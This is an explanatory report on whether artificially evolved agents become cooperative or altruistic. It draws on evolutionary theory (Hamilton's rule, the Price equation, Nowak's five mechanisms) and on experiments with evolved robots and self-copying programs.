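# Would Artificially Evolved Agents Become Cooperative and Altruistic?

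## What would it mean for an evolved program to be altruistic?

Artificial evolution produces computer programs, robot controllers and other artefacts through repeated copying, variation and selection, imitating biological evolution. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that an intelligent machine might be too hard to design by hand, and that mutation and selective reproduction could produce one instead. Algorithms based on this idea followed in the 1960s, and the first experiments with autonomous robots in the early 1990s (Floreano and Keller, 2010, *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*).

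Natural selection produced humans, who can infer what others are thinking, feel others' distress, and sometimes help others even when doing so leaves them worse off. Selection might produce the same capacities in artificial agents, depending on how the agents reproduce, which other agents they meet, and what determines which of them leave copies. Whether evolved agents would be altruistic also depends on what "altruism" means, because biologists use the word differently from everyday speakers, and a program can be altruistic in one sense but not the other.

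### What selection requires

In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ (variation), some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (differential reproduction), and offspring resemble their parents (heredity). Lewontin described heredity as the inheritance of reproductive success itself, but Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that it is enough to inherit a trait associated with that success. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height makes no difference to anyone's success from then on.

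These principles do not require genes or bodies. Lewontin stressed that they specify no mechanism of inheritance and apply to any entities that vary, reproduce and pass on their traits. They do not require scarcity either. If two bacterial strains grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster will still take over. According to Godfrey-Smith, the variation does not have to be random, which matters for software because new variants may come from a programmer or from a language model that edits code.

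Evolution stops if any of the three is missing. Hintze (2026) observes in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a language model that reproduces by copying its own file of weights cannot evolve, because its copies are perfect. Selection can act only if copying errors, or some other source of difference, make the copies vary. It matters little whether something copies itself or is copied by something else. Engineers often improve bus schedules with evolutionary algorithms, in which an outside program copies the schedules.

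### One generation, step by step

Neuroevolution applies this method to neural networks. A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects the next. Floreano and Keller describe an early case with a small two-wheeled robot in a looping maze. Eight distance sensors fed eight input units, which fed two output units, one for each wheel. The weights between inputs and outputs determined the robot's behaviour, and a string of bits, the genome, encoded those weights.

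The experimenters started with a population of 80 random genomes. They translated each one into a network, let the resulting robot drive, and scored it with a fitness function, a formula that rewarded efficient movement through the maze. They then paired the highest-scoring genomes, exchanged stretches of bits between partners, and changed a few bits at random. This produced a new population, which they tested and scored in the same way. No one worked out what any given robot had done wrong, but within 100 generations most of the robots drove without collisions.

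The robots also evolved habits that nobody had specified. The fitness function did not favour a direction of travel, yet the best robots all moved with their better-equipped side in front, since those that began the other way tended to hit corners. They also settled at about half their top speed, because the sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds and a faster robot hit the wall before detecting it. What evolves therefore depends on the whole setting, including the robots' sensors and surroundings, as well as on the fitness function.

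Newer versions often let the agents learn before scoring them. In *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025), 150 agents each practise for 1,000 episodes. The best 15 then become parents, the top two survive unchanged, and 148 offspring replace the rest. The offspring inherit their parents' starting weights but none of what the parents learned. Software could just as easily pass on the learning too, which biologists call Lamarckian inheritance. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) counts later AI models that inherit learned improvements as a case of it.

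Most neural networks in use today come from a different procedure, gradient descent, which works on a single network with a training target, without a population or reproduction. It calculates how the network's error would change if each weight moved a little, shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. According to *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), gradient-based methods have the strongest current results in fields from robot walking to the fine-tuning of language models. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that with very small mutations, neuroevolution amounts to gradient descent plus random noise. But their result concerns a fixed measure of error. Helping and cheating arise when an agent's success depends on what the other agents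 in the population do, and the target then moves as the population changes. Selection can also act on networks that gradient descent has made. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a training run as the development of one individual, and the finished models, which people copy, modify or abandon, as the population.

### Helping, in three senses

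Fitness is the expected number of copies or offspring an agent leaves, relative to its competitors. In *Social semantics* (2007), the biologists West, Griffin and Gardner classify social behaviour by its effect on the fitness of the actor and the recipient. A behaviour is mutually beneficial if both gain, selfish if the actor gains and the recipient loses, altruistic if the actor loses and the recipient gains, and spiteful if both lose.

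This scheme has two rules, and ignoring them causes much confusion. First, an act's effects on fitness are counted over the agent's whole lifetime. An agent that helps today and receives more help in return next week has gained overall, so West and colleagues insist that what biologists have long called "reciprocal altruism" is not altruism. Second, the comparison must include the whole breeding population, not just the agents nearby. Suppose two agents each start with a fitness of 1, and one gives up 0.2 to produce a benefit of 0.6, which the two share equally. The helper ends with 1.1 and its partner with 1.3. Some authors would call the helper altruistic because it fell behind its partner, but it gained by helping, since its fitness would have stayed at 1 if it had done nothing.

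Cooperation is a broader term than altruism. West and colleagues use it for behaviour that benefits another individual and that selection favours at least partly because of that benefit. An elephant's dung feeds beetles, but that is not why elephants produce it, so producing it is not cooperation. Their definition includes all altruism and some mutual benefit. Floreano and Keller use the word only for mutual benefit.

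All of these definitions leave out motive. Altruism in the biological sense requires no conscious intention to help, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* notes, whereas in ordinary speech the intention is the whole point. Psychological altruism is helping that is motivated by the other's welfare for its own sake. It is easy to find cases that meet one description and not the others:

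- Two species of bacteria feed on each other's waste, and one evolves to produce more of it because a better-fed partner returns more. Both gain and neither has motives, so this is mutually beneficial cooperation only.
- Ant workers groom their queen and raise her offspring while largely giving up offspring of their own. That is evolutionary altruism, and it needs no thought about the queen's welfare.
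- A woman of eighty sits with a dying stranger because she does not want him to be alone. Neither of them will have more children, so fitness does not come into it. Her altruism is purely psychological.

A program's behaviour is altruistic in the evolutionary sense if it lowers the number of copies the program leaves over its lifetime and raises the number another program leaves. We can check this by counting copies, and even robots with fewer than fifteen neurons can meet this definition. Psychological altruism is much harder to establish because it depends on what produces the behaviour inside the program, and this may differ completely between two programs that help equally often.

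### Understanding others and caring about them

People use the word "empathy" for several different capacities. One is theory of mind, the ability to represent what another agent believes, wants or intends. Another is sharing a feeling. Newborns often start crying when they hear another newborn cry, although they have no idea why the other is upset. A third is concern, which means wanting things to go well for the other. Concern does not require a shared feeling. A surgeon may care a great deal about a patient without feeling any of the patient's pain during the operation.

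Selection that makes agents better at predicting one another does not necessarily make them kinder, because prediction helps cheats as well as helpers. A confidence trickster, for example, needs a good theory of mind to know what the victim believes, what the victim would conclude from a forged letter, and what the victim wants badly enough to stop checking. Sharing the victim's distress would hinder the trickster, and real concern for the victim would stop the fraud.

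Behaviour can also suggest theory of mind when there is little reason to think an agent has it. Floreano and Keller report an experiment in which predator and prey robots evolved together. At one stage the prey raced along the walls, and the predators evolved to back against a wall and wait. The prey detected them too late, because a predator's body reflected less infrared light than the white wall. Selection favoured any network that caught prey sooner, and a small network connecting sensors to wheels can do that without representing the prey's point of view, even if an onlooker might think the predator knew what the prey could sense.

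### Why helping is a problem

The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, a player receives:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns a player 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

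Defection can spread even if no agent reasons. Suppose each agent's payoff is its number of offspring, offspring inherit their parent's choice, and agents are paired at random for a single round. If a share *p* of the population cooperates, a cooperator has 3*p* offspring on average and a defector has 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. The defector has 1 + *p* more, so defectors do better however many cooperators there are. A population that starts half and half will be one third cooperators in the next generation, then about 18%, then about 6%. Meanwhile the average payoff falls from 2.25 towards 1, so favouring the more successful individuals in every generation leaves the population worse off.

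Cooperating in this game is evolutionary altruism because the actor loses 1 or 2 points and the other player gains 3 or 4. The gloomy result depends on players being paired at random and meeting only once. Helping that lowers the helper's own score can spread if helpers meet other helpers often enough, a condition that the biologist W. D. Hamilton expressed as an inequality now known as Hamilton's rule.

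### Who or what does the selecting

In the maze experiment, people decided what counted as success. Most neuroevolution works this way; *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) notes that much of the literature scores agents against fairly explicit objectives. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, call this a "breeder" scenario: humans impose the criteria and control reproduction, as a farmer does with cattle. In an "ecosystem" scenario, which systems leave copies depends on their own success at persisting and spreading in an open environment. A breeder can select for helpfulness directly, whereas an ecosystem favors it only if it helps systems persist and spread.

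Hintze's experiments with very small self-copying language models show how far the two can diverge. In one, Hintze gave each of 100 models the same computation budget and did not score them. A model that needed less computation to train could produce more offspring, and one that copied itself accurately had more working offspring. Over 16 generations, the proportion of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%. In an earlier run, Hintze had acted more like a breeder and picked parents by how fast they replicated. A mutant appeared that was very fast because it barely trained its model. It filled 99 of the 100 parent slots in generation 17, but its offspring could not replicate, and the population died out in generation 18.

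The two scenarios are not sharply distinct. Hintze also set the budget in the successful run, and a company that keeps whichever model customers prefer lets those customers make part of the decision. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but want measurable thresholds before regulators rely on it. How close real AI systems have come to an ecosystem is disputed, though Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, accept that the self-copying observed in current systems is not yet a result of evolution.

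### What counts as evolved

Researchers apply the word "evolved" to very different things, most recently to language-model agents, which are language models that act in an environment. A written instruction called a system prompt usually steers these agents.

| What evolves | What offspring inherit | Usual source of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Robot controllers | Connection weights, coded as a genome | Random changes and recombination |
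| Self-copying programs | The program's own code | Copying errors |
| Simulated neural networks | Weights, sometimes also the wiring | Random changes |
| Prompts for language-model agents | The text of the prompt | Rewriting, often by a language model |

The starting points differ even more than the mechanisms. The robots in the maze began with random weights, so selection built whatever they could do at the end. A language-model agent begins with a model already trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including much about fairness, gratitude and revenge. If generous prompts spread through a population of such agents, this is evidence that selection favors generosity over the other available kinds of conduct under those rules, but not that selection could produce generosity from nothing. Experiments with the robots can show that helping that disadvantages the helper arises from random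 beginnings, but networks that small are poor evidence about motives. Findings about when selection favors helping are the most likely to carry over from one kind of agent to another, since they depend mainly on the payoffs and on who meets whom. Even these need checking wherever copying or competition works differently.

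## When does natural selection favour helping at a cost?

Costly helping can spread if helpers receive more help than non-helpers do, and if the extra help is worth more than what they give up. In the donation game, an agent that helps loses *c* offspring (the cost) and its partner gains *b* (the benefit). Not helping has no effect on either agent. As long as *b* is larger than *c*, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, two helpers gain 2 each and two non-helpers gain nothing. If a helper meets a non-helper, the helper loses 1 and the non-helper gains 3.

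### How much more often must helpers meet helpers?

Call a helper's chance of meeting a helper *h*, and a non-helper's chance of meeting one *d*. A helper gains *bh* − *c* on average and a non-helper gains *bd*, so helpers leave more offspring if

*b*(*h* − *d*) > *c*

If agents meet at random, *h* and *d* are equal, so the left side is zero and selection doesn't favour helping, however large the benefit. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the gap between *h* and *d* must exceed one third. Biologists call this gap assortment. *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism* (Fletcher and Doebeli, 2009) argues that every theory of how altruism evolves depends on assortment, and that the theories differ mainly in what produces it.

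Family life is one thing that produces it. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, describes a population in which each agent has a fraction *r* of its meetings with relatives who behave as it does, and the rest with random members of the population. If a share *p* of the population helps, a helper meets a helper with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*, and a non-helper does so with probability (1 − *r*)*p*. The difference is *r*, so the condition becomes

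*rb* > *c*

This is Hamilton's rule. The share of helpers cancels out, so the rule is the same whether helpers are rare or common. If 10% of the population helps and *r* is 0.5, a helper has a 55% chance of meeting a helper and a non-helper has a 5% chance. The helper gains 0.65 on average and the non-helper gains 0.15.

Relatedness is 1/2 for brothers and 1/8 for cousins. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins, which is the break-even point. If *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, selection favours helping a brother, because 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 is more than 1, but not a cousin, because 1/8 × 3 = 0.375 is less than 1. Relatedness measures how much more likely than average the recipient is to carry the helper's variant, rather than overall genetic similarity. If everyone in a population carries the same variant, helping a random neighbour cannot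 make it more common. Relatedness is negative if the recipient is less likely than average to carry the variant, and selection may then favour spite.

Assortment can favour helping even between unrelated agents, because the help only has to reach others that help, whatever makes them do so. Fletcher and Doebeli imagine bacteria that can make a useful enzyme in two ways, one switched on by gene variant A and the other by variant B. An experimenter always pairs A-carriers with B-carriers, and pairs the bacteria that make no enzyme with each other. Both variants spread, although no A-carrier helps another A-carrier. A visible label could also bring helpers together, but a mutant that displayed the label without helping would do even better.

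Helpers can also meet each other less often than chance would predict. If each helper in a group of four gives up 1 unit to produce 8, which the group shares equally, it gets 2 back and so gains 1 even if nobody else helps. But if every group contains exactly one helper, each helper gains 1 while the other three members gain 2 each, so non-helpers leave more offspring.

### The Price equation

The same argument works for any trait, social or not, with an equation that George Price published in 1970. Give each agent a score *z* for the trait, for example 1 if it helps and 0 if it does not, and write *f* for its number of offspring. A bar marks an average over the population, and Δ marks a change from one generation to the next:

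*f̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*f*, *z*) + E(*f* Δ*z*)

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) calls the two parts on the right the selection term and the mutation term. The selection term is the covariance between offspring and score, which is positive if agents with higher scores tend to have more offspring. The mutation term measures how much offspring differ from their parents, weighting each parent by its number of offspring. It is zero if copying is perfect.

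Suppose two helpers meet each other, two non-helpers meet each other, and every agent has one offspring plus its payoff from the donation game. The helpers have three offspring each and the non-helpers have one each, so the share of helpers rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The average number of offspring is 2, so the left side of the equation is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, which equals the covariance. If a copying error then turns one of the helpers' six offspring into a non-helper, the second term becomes −0.25, and the share rises only to 0.625.

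Hamilton's rule follows if an agent's number of offspring is a baseline, minus *c* times its own score, plus *b* times its partner's score, *z′*. With perfect copying, the equation becomes

*f̄* Δ*z̄* = (*rb* − *c*) Var(*z*), where *r* = Cov(*z*, *z′*) / Var(*z*)

The variance, Var(*z*), is positive whenever the agents differ in *z*, so helping spreads if *rb* exceeds *c*. If each agent either helps or doesn't, this *r* equals *h* − *d*.

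The derivation assumes that costs and benefits add up, but often they do not. Suppose that when two helpers meet, each gains a bonus of 2 from working together. If agents meet at random, *r* is zero and the rule predicts that helping never spreads. But if a fraction *p* of the population helps, a helper gains 5*p* − 1 on average and a non-helper gains 3*p*, so helping spreads once *p* exceeds one half. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) handles such cases by adding a term for each interaction, with its own benefit and relatedness. The simple rule can still work when some of its assumptions fail. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (2011), it correctly predicted when robots would evolve altruism, even though the effects of their genes did not add up.

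### Five mechanisms

Nowak gives five mechanisms that can make helping pay, and a minimum ratio of benefit to cost for each.

| Mechanism | What the symbols mean | Condition | With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | *r*: relatedness | *b*/*c* > 1/*r* | *r* above 1/3 |
| Direct reciprocity | *w*: chance that the same two agents meet again | *b*/*c* > 1/*w* | *w* above 1/3 |
| Indirect reciprocity | *q*: chance of knowing another agent's reputation | *b*/*c* > 1/*q* | *q* above 1/3 |
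| Networks | *k*: number of neighbours | *b*/*c* > *k* | fewer than 3 neighbours |
| Group selection | *n*: maximum group size; *m*: number of groups | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m* | *n* less than twice *m* |

When the condition for kin selection, networks or groups is met, helpers do better than non-helpers whether helpers are rare or common. Meeting the condition for either kind of reciprocity only means that helpers who are already common can resist non-helpers.

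**Kin selection** is Hamilton's rule applied to relatives. Its most striking products are the sterile workers found in ants, termites, and some bees and wasps. A gene variant that made every carrier sterile would disappear at once. *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality* (2015) explains that the variant has to be conditional: it stops workers from reproducing, but the relatives they help can carry it and pass it on.

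**Direct reciprocity** means helping those who have helped you. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which helps in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. A pair plays 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average, so two tit-for-tat players each gain (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*). An agent that never helps gets *b* from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing afterwards. With *w* = 0.5, the tit-for-tat player gains 4 and the agent that never helps gains 3, so tit-for-tat can persist once it is common. It has more trouble spreading when it is rare, because a lone reciprocator loses 1 to every partner and gets nothing back. At *w* = 0.5, reciprocators have to make up more than half the population before they do better than agents that never help. At *w* = 0.9, about 6% is enough.

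Mistakes also cause trouble, because one accidental refusal between two tit-for-tat players starts a long run of retaliation. Nowak describes a more generous version that forgives a refusal with probability 1 − *c*/*b*, which is two times in three with these numbers.

**Indirect reciprocity** means helping those known to have helped others. In Nowak's model, helpers refuse to help only those they know to be non-helpers, and they recognise a non-helper with probability *q*. In a population of helpers, a helper gains 2 and a non-helper gains 3(1 − *q*), so the helper does better if *q* exceeds 1/3. The same two agents never need to meet again, but someone has to observe who helps, remember it and tell others, and Nowak thinks this requires language.

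Cooperation based on reputation also needs a rule for judging refusals. If observers think badly of anyone who refuses to help, an agent that refuses to help a cheat damages its own reputation. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, looked for rules that work in groups of three, where a player may face one partner in good standing and one in bad standing. They found 128 combinations of rule and strategy that kept cooperation high even when it brought only a small net benefit. In all of them, players contribute if both partners are in good standing, and a player in good standing can withhold its contribution without losing that standing if exactly one partner is in bad standing. Twelve of these combinations could also leave a population stuck with nearly everyone in bad standing.

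**On a network**, each agent interacts only with its *k* neighbours, and a helper pays *c* to give *b* to each of them. Helping can spread without memory because offspring settle near their parents, so helpers form clusters and help each other. With *b*/*c* = 3, helping can spread on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, but not on a square grid, where everyone has four. This result assumes that the population is large, that these interactions have only a small effect on fitness, and that a random agent dies first and its neighbours then compete to fill the gap. *Social evolution in structured populations* (Débarre, Hauert and Doebeli, 2014) notes that in earlier models the outcome could depend on whether deaths came before births. Such details matter partly because a helper's neighbours may compete with its offspring for the same places, which can cancel the advantage of helping.

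In Nowak's model of **group selection**, helpers help everyone in their own group, and offspring stay in their parent's group. A group that reaches its maximum size occasionally splits in two, and another group then dies out. Non-helpers reproduce faster than helpers within any mixed group, but groups of helpers grow and split faster than groups of non-helpers. With 100 groups of up to 100 agents, selection favours helping if *b*/*c* exceeds 2. Migration raises this threshold by 1 for each migrant that a group receives, on average, during its lifetime. A ratio of 3 is therefore enough without migration, but not with an average of one migrant per group.

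### Choosing partners and punishing cheats

Natural selection may favour helping even without relatives or a reputation system if agents can leave bad partners. Suppose half of a large population helps, everyone starts with a random partner, and only pairs of helpers stay together, while everyone else is randomly paired again each round. In the first round, half of the helpers and half of the non-helpers have a helping partner. In the second round, two thirds of the helpers and one third of the non-helpers do, and in the third, three quarters and one quarter. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, helpers do as well as non-helpers in the second round, do better in the third, and are ahead overall by the end of the fourth.

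Partner choice can also make agents compete to be generous. An agent that helps one partner has less help left for others, so agents may help to look like a partner worth having. *Runaway Competition* (2016) models this as a biological market. The market works only if good partners are available and looking for one takes little time or effort. An agent with little to offer may find no partner.

Punishment changes the payoffs directly. If refusing to help saves an agent 1 unit of payoff but brings a fine of 2, the agent does better by helping. But suppose imposing the fine lowers the punisher's own payoff by 0.5. An agent that helps but never punishes benefits just as much from the others' cooperation and keeps the 0.5, so it has more offspring than the punishers. As such agents replace the punishers, fines become rare and refusing to help becomes advantageous again. Punishing those who fail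 to punish has the same problem, since it also lowers the payoff of whoever does it.

For this reason Nowak does not count punishment as a sixth mechanism. All the models in which it evolves rely on another mechanism, such as reputation, networks or group selection, and punishment then raises the level of cooperation. Reputation helps because people may prefer to deal with someone who stands up to cheats. Group selection helps because, when cheats are rare, punishers seldom have to punish anyone and so are at little disadvantage within their group. The least burdensome punishment for the punisher is to withhold help, which saves them *c*, provided onlookers understand why. However, punishment can also sustain behaviour that benefits nobody, such as wearing hats in a population that fines anyone without one.

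### Are kin selection and group selection rivals?

Before the 1960s, biologists often explained social behaviour by its benefit to the group or the species. Martins and Nomura (2026) recount in *Beyond formal equivalence* how George Williams and John Maynard Smith then argued that selfish individuals would usually take over altruistic groups from within. Kin selection became the standard explanation. From the 1970s, group selection returned in a more careful form called multilevel selection, which includes selection within groups as well as between them.

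The two accounts can describe the same events. For example, twenty agents could form two groups of ten, with nine helpers in the first and one in the second. Each helper gives up 1 unit of payoff to provide a benefit of 3 units, which the other nine members of its group share equally. Each agent's number of offspring is two plus its payoff.

| | Offspring per helper | Offspring per non-helper | Offspring of the whole group |
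|---|---|---|---|
| First group (9 helpers) | 3.67 | 5 | 38 |
| Second group (1 helper) | 1 | 2.33 | 22 |

Non-helpers do better than helpers in both groups. Yet 34 of the 60 offspring are helpers, so the share of helpers in the whole population rises from 50% to 57%. In terms of multilevel selection, the first group's greater output outweighs the helpers' losses within each group. In terms of kin selection, 80% of the average helper's companions are helpers, compared with 20% of the average non-helper's, so *r* is 0.6 and *rb* is 1.8, which is more than the cost of 1.

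The condition in Nowak's own model of group selection also becomes Hamilton's rule if *r* is set to *m*/(*m* + *n*). *Price's equation made clear* (2020) concludes from the mathematics that kin and group selection are two ways of describing the same process, and that the long debate between them was largely without substance.

Van Veelen (2020) disagrees in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, arguing that some group selection is not kin selection and that Hamilton's rule sometimes gets the direction of selection wrong. Whether the rule can be wrong depends on what *b* and *c* mean. If they are fixed in advance as the effects of an act, the rule fails in cases like the one above, where helpers who meet earn a bonus. If they are instead fitted to each generation's results by linear regression, which finds the best straight line through data, the rule is never wrong. But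 Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, objects that the fitted rule predicts nothing new, because the fitting starts from a change that has already happened. In his 2025 paper, van Veelen accepts that the fitted rule always gets the direction right, but adds that *b* and *c* may then shift as the population changes and no longer describe what helping does.

Biologists have argued heatedly over inclusive fitness, the method of adding up an act's effects on everyone's fitness, each multiplied by the actor's relatedness to the individual affected. In 2010 Nowak and two colleagues claimed that it was neither useful nor necessary, even for explaining sterile workers, and many leading biologists defended it. A newer group of critics wants it removed from textbooks. In *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, Wild and West (2026) reply that the supposed problems rest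 on misunderstandings.

Most of the specialist literature is less polarised. Martins and Nomura reviewed 94 studies, of which 68 discussed whether the two approaches are equivalent. Of these, 39 said equivalence depends on the case, 14 said the mathematics is equivalent but the explanations differ, 12 said the approaches are equivalent, and only 3 said they are not. One of the two reviewers did all the classifying, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

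For predicting whether helping will spread, the choice between the two accounts matters less than who receives the help and whether its effects add together. When groups themselves multiply and die out, as in Nowak's model, a full description must also include how often they do so.

### When repayment ends

Reciprocity can be described as assortment, because tit-for-tat directs most of its help to partners that help. Fletcher and Zwick (2004), in *Hamilton's Rule Applied to Reciprocal Altruism*, showed that a general form of Hamilton's rule covers reciprocity. But reciprocity and kin selection produce different behaviour, because reciprocity favours helping partners that return the help, while kin selection can favour helping relatives that never do.

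A reciprocator gains only if its partner returns the help. With *w* = 0.9, two tit-for-tat players earn 20 each, and an agent that exploited one of them would earn 3. If *w* falls to 0.2, the tit-for-tat players earn 2.5 each and exploiting one still earns 3, so selection favours the agent that never helps. A tit-for-tat player stops helping one round after its partner does. But if agents that used to meet repeatedly begin to meet only once, tit-for-tat players still help each new partner, and selection takes generations to remove the habit.

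Kin selection can favour helping a relative who will never be able to return the help, and even helping that kills the helper. An ant worker gets nothing back from the sisters she raises, but the gene variant behind her helping spreads when sisters that carry it reproduce. This kind of helping depends on the recipient being likely to carry the variant, which animals often judge by rough cues. For example, a warbler feeds the chicks in its nest, which are usually its own, but it will also feed a cuckoo chick that hatches there.

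The difference matters most when one partner becomes much more capable than the other. Nowak points out that direct reciprocity requires both partners to be able to give help that benefits the recipient more than it costs the giver. A partner that no longer needs anything the other can provide loses nothing if the exchange stops. Kin selection can favour helping a relative that cannot help in return, such as a newborn.

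## Has altruism evolved in robots and digital organisms?

Altruism has evolved in several experiments. Robots that started with random neural networks, and programs that at first could only copy themselves, evolved to help others to their own disadvantage. They nearly always helped close relatives, often clones. Some of the behaviour that experimenters called altruism also benefited the helper, as measured by the number of copies it left.

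### Robots that could share their food

Markus Waibel, Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller ran the clearest test, in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*. They simulated small wheeled robots, eight to an arena half a metre across, which earned points by pushing food items to a white wall. Each robot's six sensors fed a neural network with 33 connection weights, all random at the start. Two outputs drove the wheels, and a third determined whether the robot kept the points for a delivered item or got nothing while the other seven divided a separate reward equally. The experimenters set the size of both rewards, so they knew the cost and benefit of sharing, which biologists can rarely measure in animals.

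They controlled relatedness (*r*) by cloning. It is 1 in a group of eight clones and 0 in a group drawn at random from the population. In a group of seven clones and one outsider it is 0.75, because two members picked at random are clones of each other three times in four. The robots could not recognise or remember one another, so they could not favour their own clones within a group.

Waibel and colleagues evolved 20 populations of robots for 500 generations under each combination of five levels of relatedness (*r*) and five ratios of cost to benefit (*c*/*b*). The robots began by sharing about half of their food. They ended up sharing nearly all of it wherever *r* was greater than *c*/*b*, and almost none wherever *r* was smaller. When the two were equal, selection favoured neither behaviour and the populations diverged, varying more than ten times as much as in the other conditions. Unrelated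 robots kept their food even when sharing cost only 1% of the benefit.

This sharing is altruism in the strict evolutionary sense. A robot that stopped sharing would have scored more points and left more copies of itself, since its companions could not retaliate.

Martin Nowak, whose five rules appeared in the previous section, objected that the study does not show whether Hamilton's rule works in real biological systems (MIT Technology Review, 2011). The article noted that he had written against the rule. His objection is fair if the question is about ants, but it matters less here because this report is about artificial agents.

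A more relevant worry is whether the test could have failed. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* argues that testing the rule is pointless if researchers fit the costs and benefits by regression, because the fitted rule always holds. Waibel and colleagues fixed the rewards in advance, so their result could have contradicted the rule. But they also made the rewards add up and made a robot's expected number of offspring proportional to its points. Under those conditions the rule follows almost by arithmetic, as the derivation from the Price equation showed. The open question was whether complex genetic effects would make the rule fail. They did not, although around 40% of the single mutations the team tested changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter, and in nearly 60% of cases the effect of one mutation depended on another.

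In an earlier experiment described by Floreano and Keller, robots of the same type had no output for sharing. The arena held ten robots, small tokens that one robot could push, and large tokens that needed at least two. A small token earned a point for the robot that delivered it, and a large one earned a point for all ten. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, while related robots evolved to push the large ones together, giving up some of their own score.

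### How the choice of parents changes the result

In the food-sharing experiment, a robot with twice as many points could expect twice as many offspring. Many evolutionary algorithms work differently. Some rank the agents and use only the ranks, and others draw a few agents at random and copy the best of them. Lichocki, Floreano and Keller (2013), in *Selection methods regulate evolution of cooperation in digital evolution*, calculated what this does to helping. Their agents played a prisoner's dilemma for points, and *r* was the share of meetings in which an agent was certain to face its own strategy. If helping costs 1 point and gives the partner 3, the conditions are:

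| Method of choosing parents | Helpers can invade a population of non-helpers if | Non-helpers can invade a population of helpers if |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to points | *r* > 1/3 | *r* < 1/3 |
| In proportion to rank | *r* > 1/2 | *r* < 1/2 |
| Best of five drawn at random | *r* > 1/5 | *r* < 4/5 |

If the best of five agents reproduces, helpers and non-helpers coexist over a wide range of relatedness. Raising the benefit from 3 points to 30 would change only the first row. Rankings and tournaments use only the order of the scores, so a huge benefit counts no more than a modest one. This is consistent with Hamilton's rule, which counts offspring rather than points. An engineer can therefore make agents more or less helpful by changing the selection method, a technical setting that Lichocki and colleagues complain researchers rarely justify.

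Designers can also copy whole teams instead of individuals. In *Evolution of Altruistic Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues compared four algorithms. Each algorithm used either teams of clones or mixed teams, and copied either the best individuals or the best teams.

They first tried the four algorithms on teams of 20 simulated ants, with four small food items and four large ones. An ant could carry a small item alone and earned 1 point. A large item took two ants and earned 16 points, which the whole team shared, so each ant got 0.8. An ant that worked on a large item instead of a small one therefore gave up 0.2 points while its team gained far more. In mixed teams under individual selection, fewer than 10% of ants specialised in large items. Such ants became common under the other three algorithms, especially when the experimenters copied whole teams. Teams of clones scored higher than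 mixed teams, and selecting teams rather than individuals made no significant difference for clones.

The second task used teams of ten robots with neural networks. Food and poison both gave off red light, and the robots could tell them apart only on arrival. Each robot could switch on a blue light. Only eight could feed at once, so a robot that attracted others to the food risked losing its own place. In mixed teams under individual selection, robots that could signal performed 4.7% worse than robots whose lights did not work. Under the other three algorithms, they performed between 7.1% and 16.7% better. When the experimenters used clones and copied whole teams, 12 of 20 populations evolved to light up near food and 8 near poison. Signalling food worked better, but none of the eight switched to it, because a robot that changed its signal would have misled teammates that still responded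 in the old way.

Only some of this helping was altruism. When the experimenters copied whole teams, an ant that helped with a large item lost 0.2 points but raised its own expected number of copies, because that number depended on the team's total. West and colleagues call this kind of helping mutually beneficial cooperation. Helping reduced an ant's own expected number of copies only under individual selection, where helping became common only among clones. Floreano and colleagues recommend that engineers use clones and team selection, partly because nobody then has to work out what each robot contributed. That is good advice for anyone who wants robots to cooperate, but these methods work largely by removing the conflict that would make altruism necessary.

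### Why the robots did not return favours

André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, gave simulated robots ample opportunity to evolve reciprocity. The robots foraged in pairs and kept the same partner throughout a trial. Sometimes one got stuck and turned from green to blue. It could eventually free itself, but it did so five times faster if its partner drove up and waited beside it, which left the partner less time to forage.

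Robots paired with clones evolved to stop foraging and rescue a stuck partner, about four times as often as would happen through chance encounters. Robots paired with unrelated partners helped at about a seventh of the chance rate. They steered around a stuck partner because they could get trapped in a collision.

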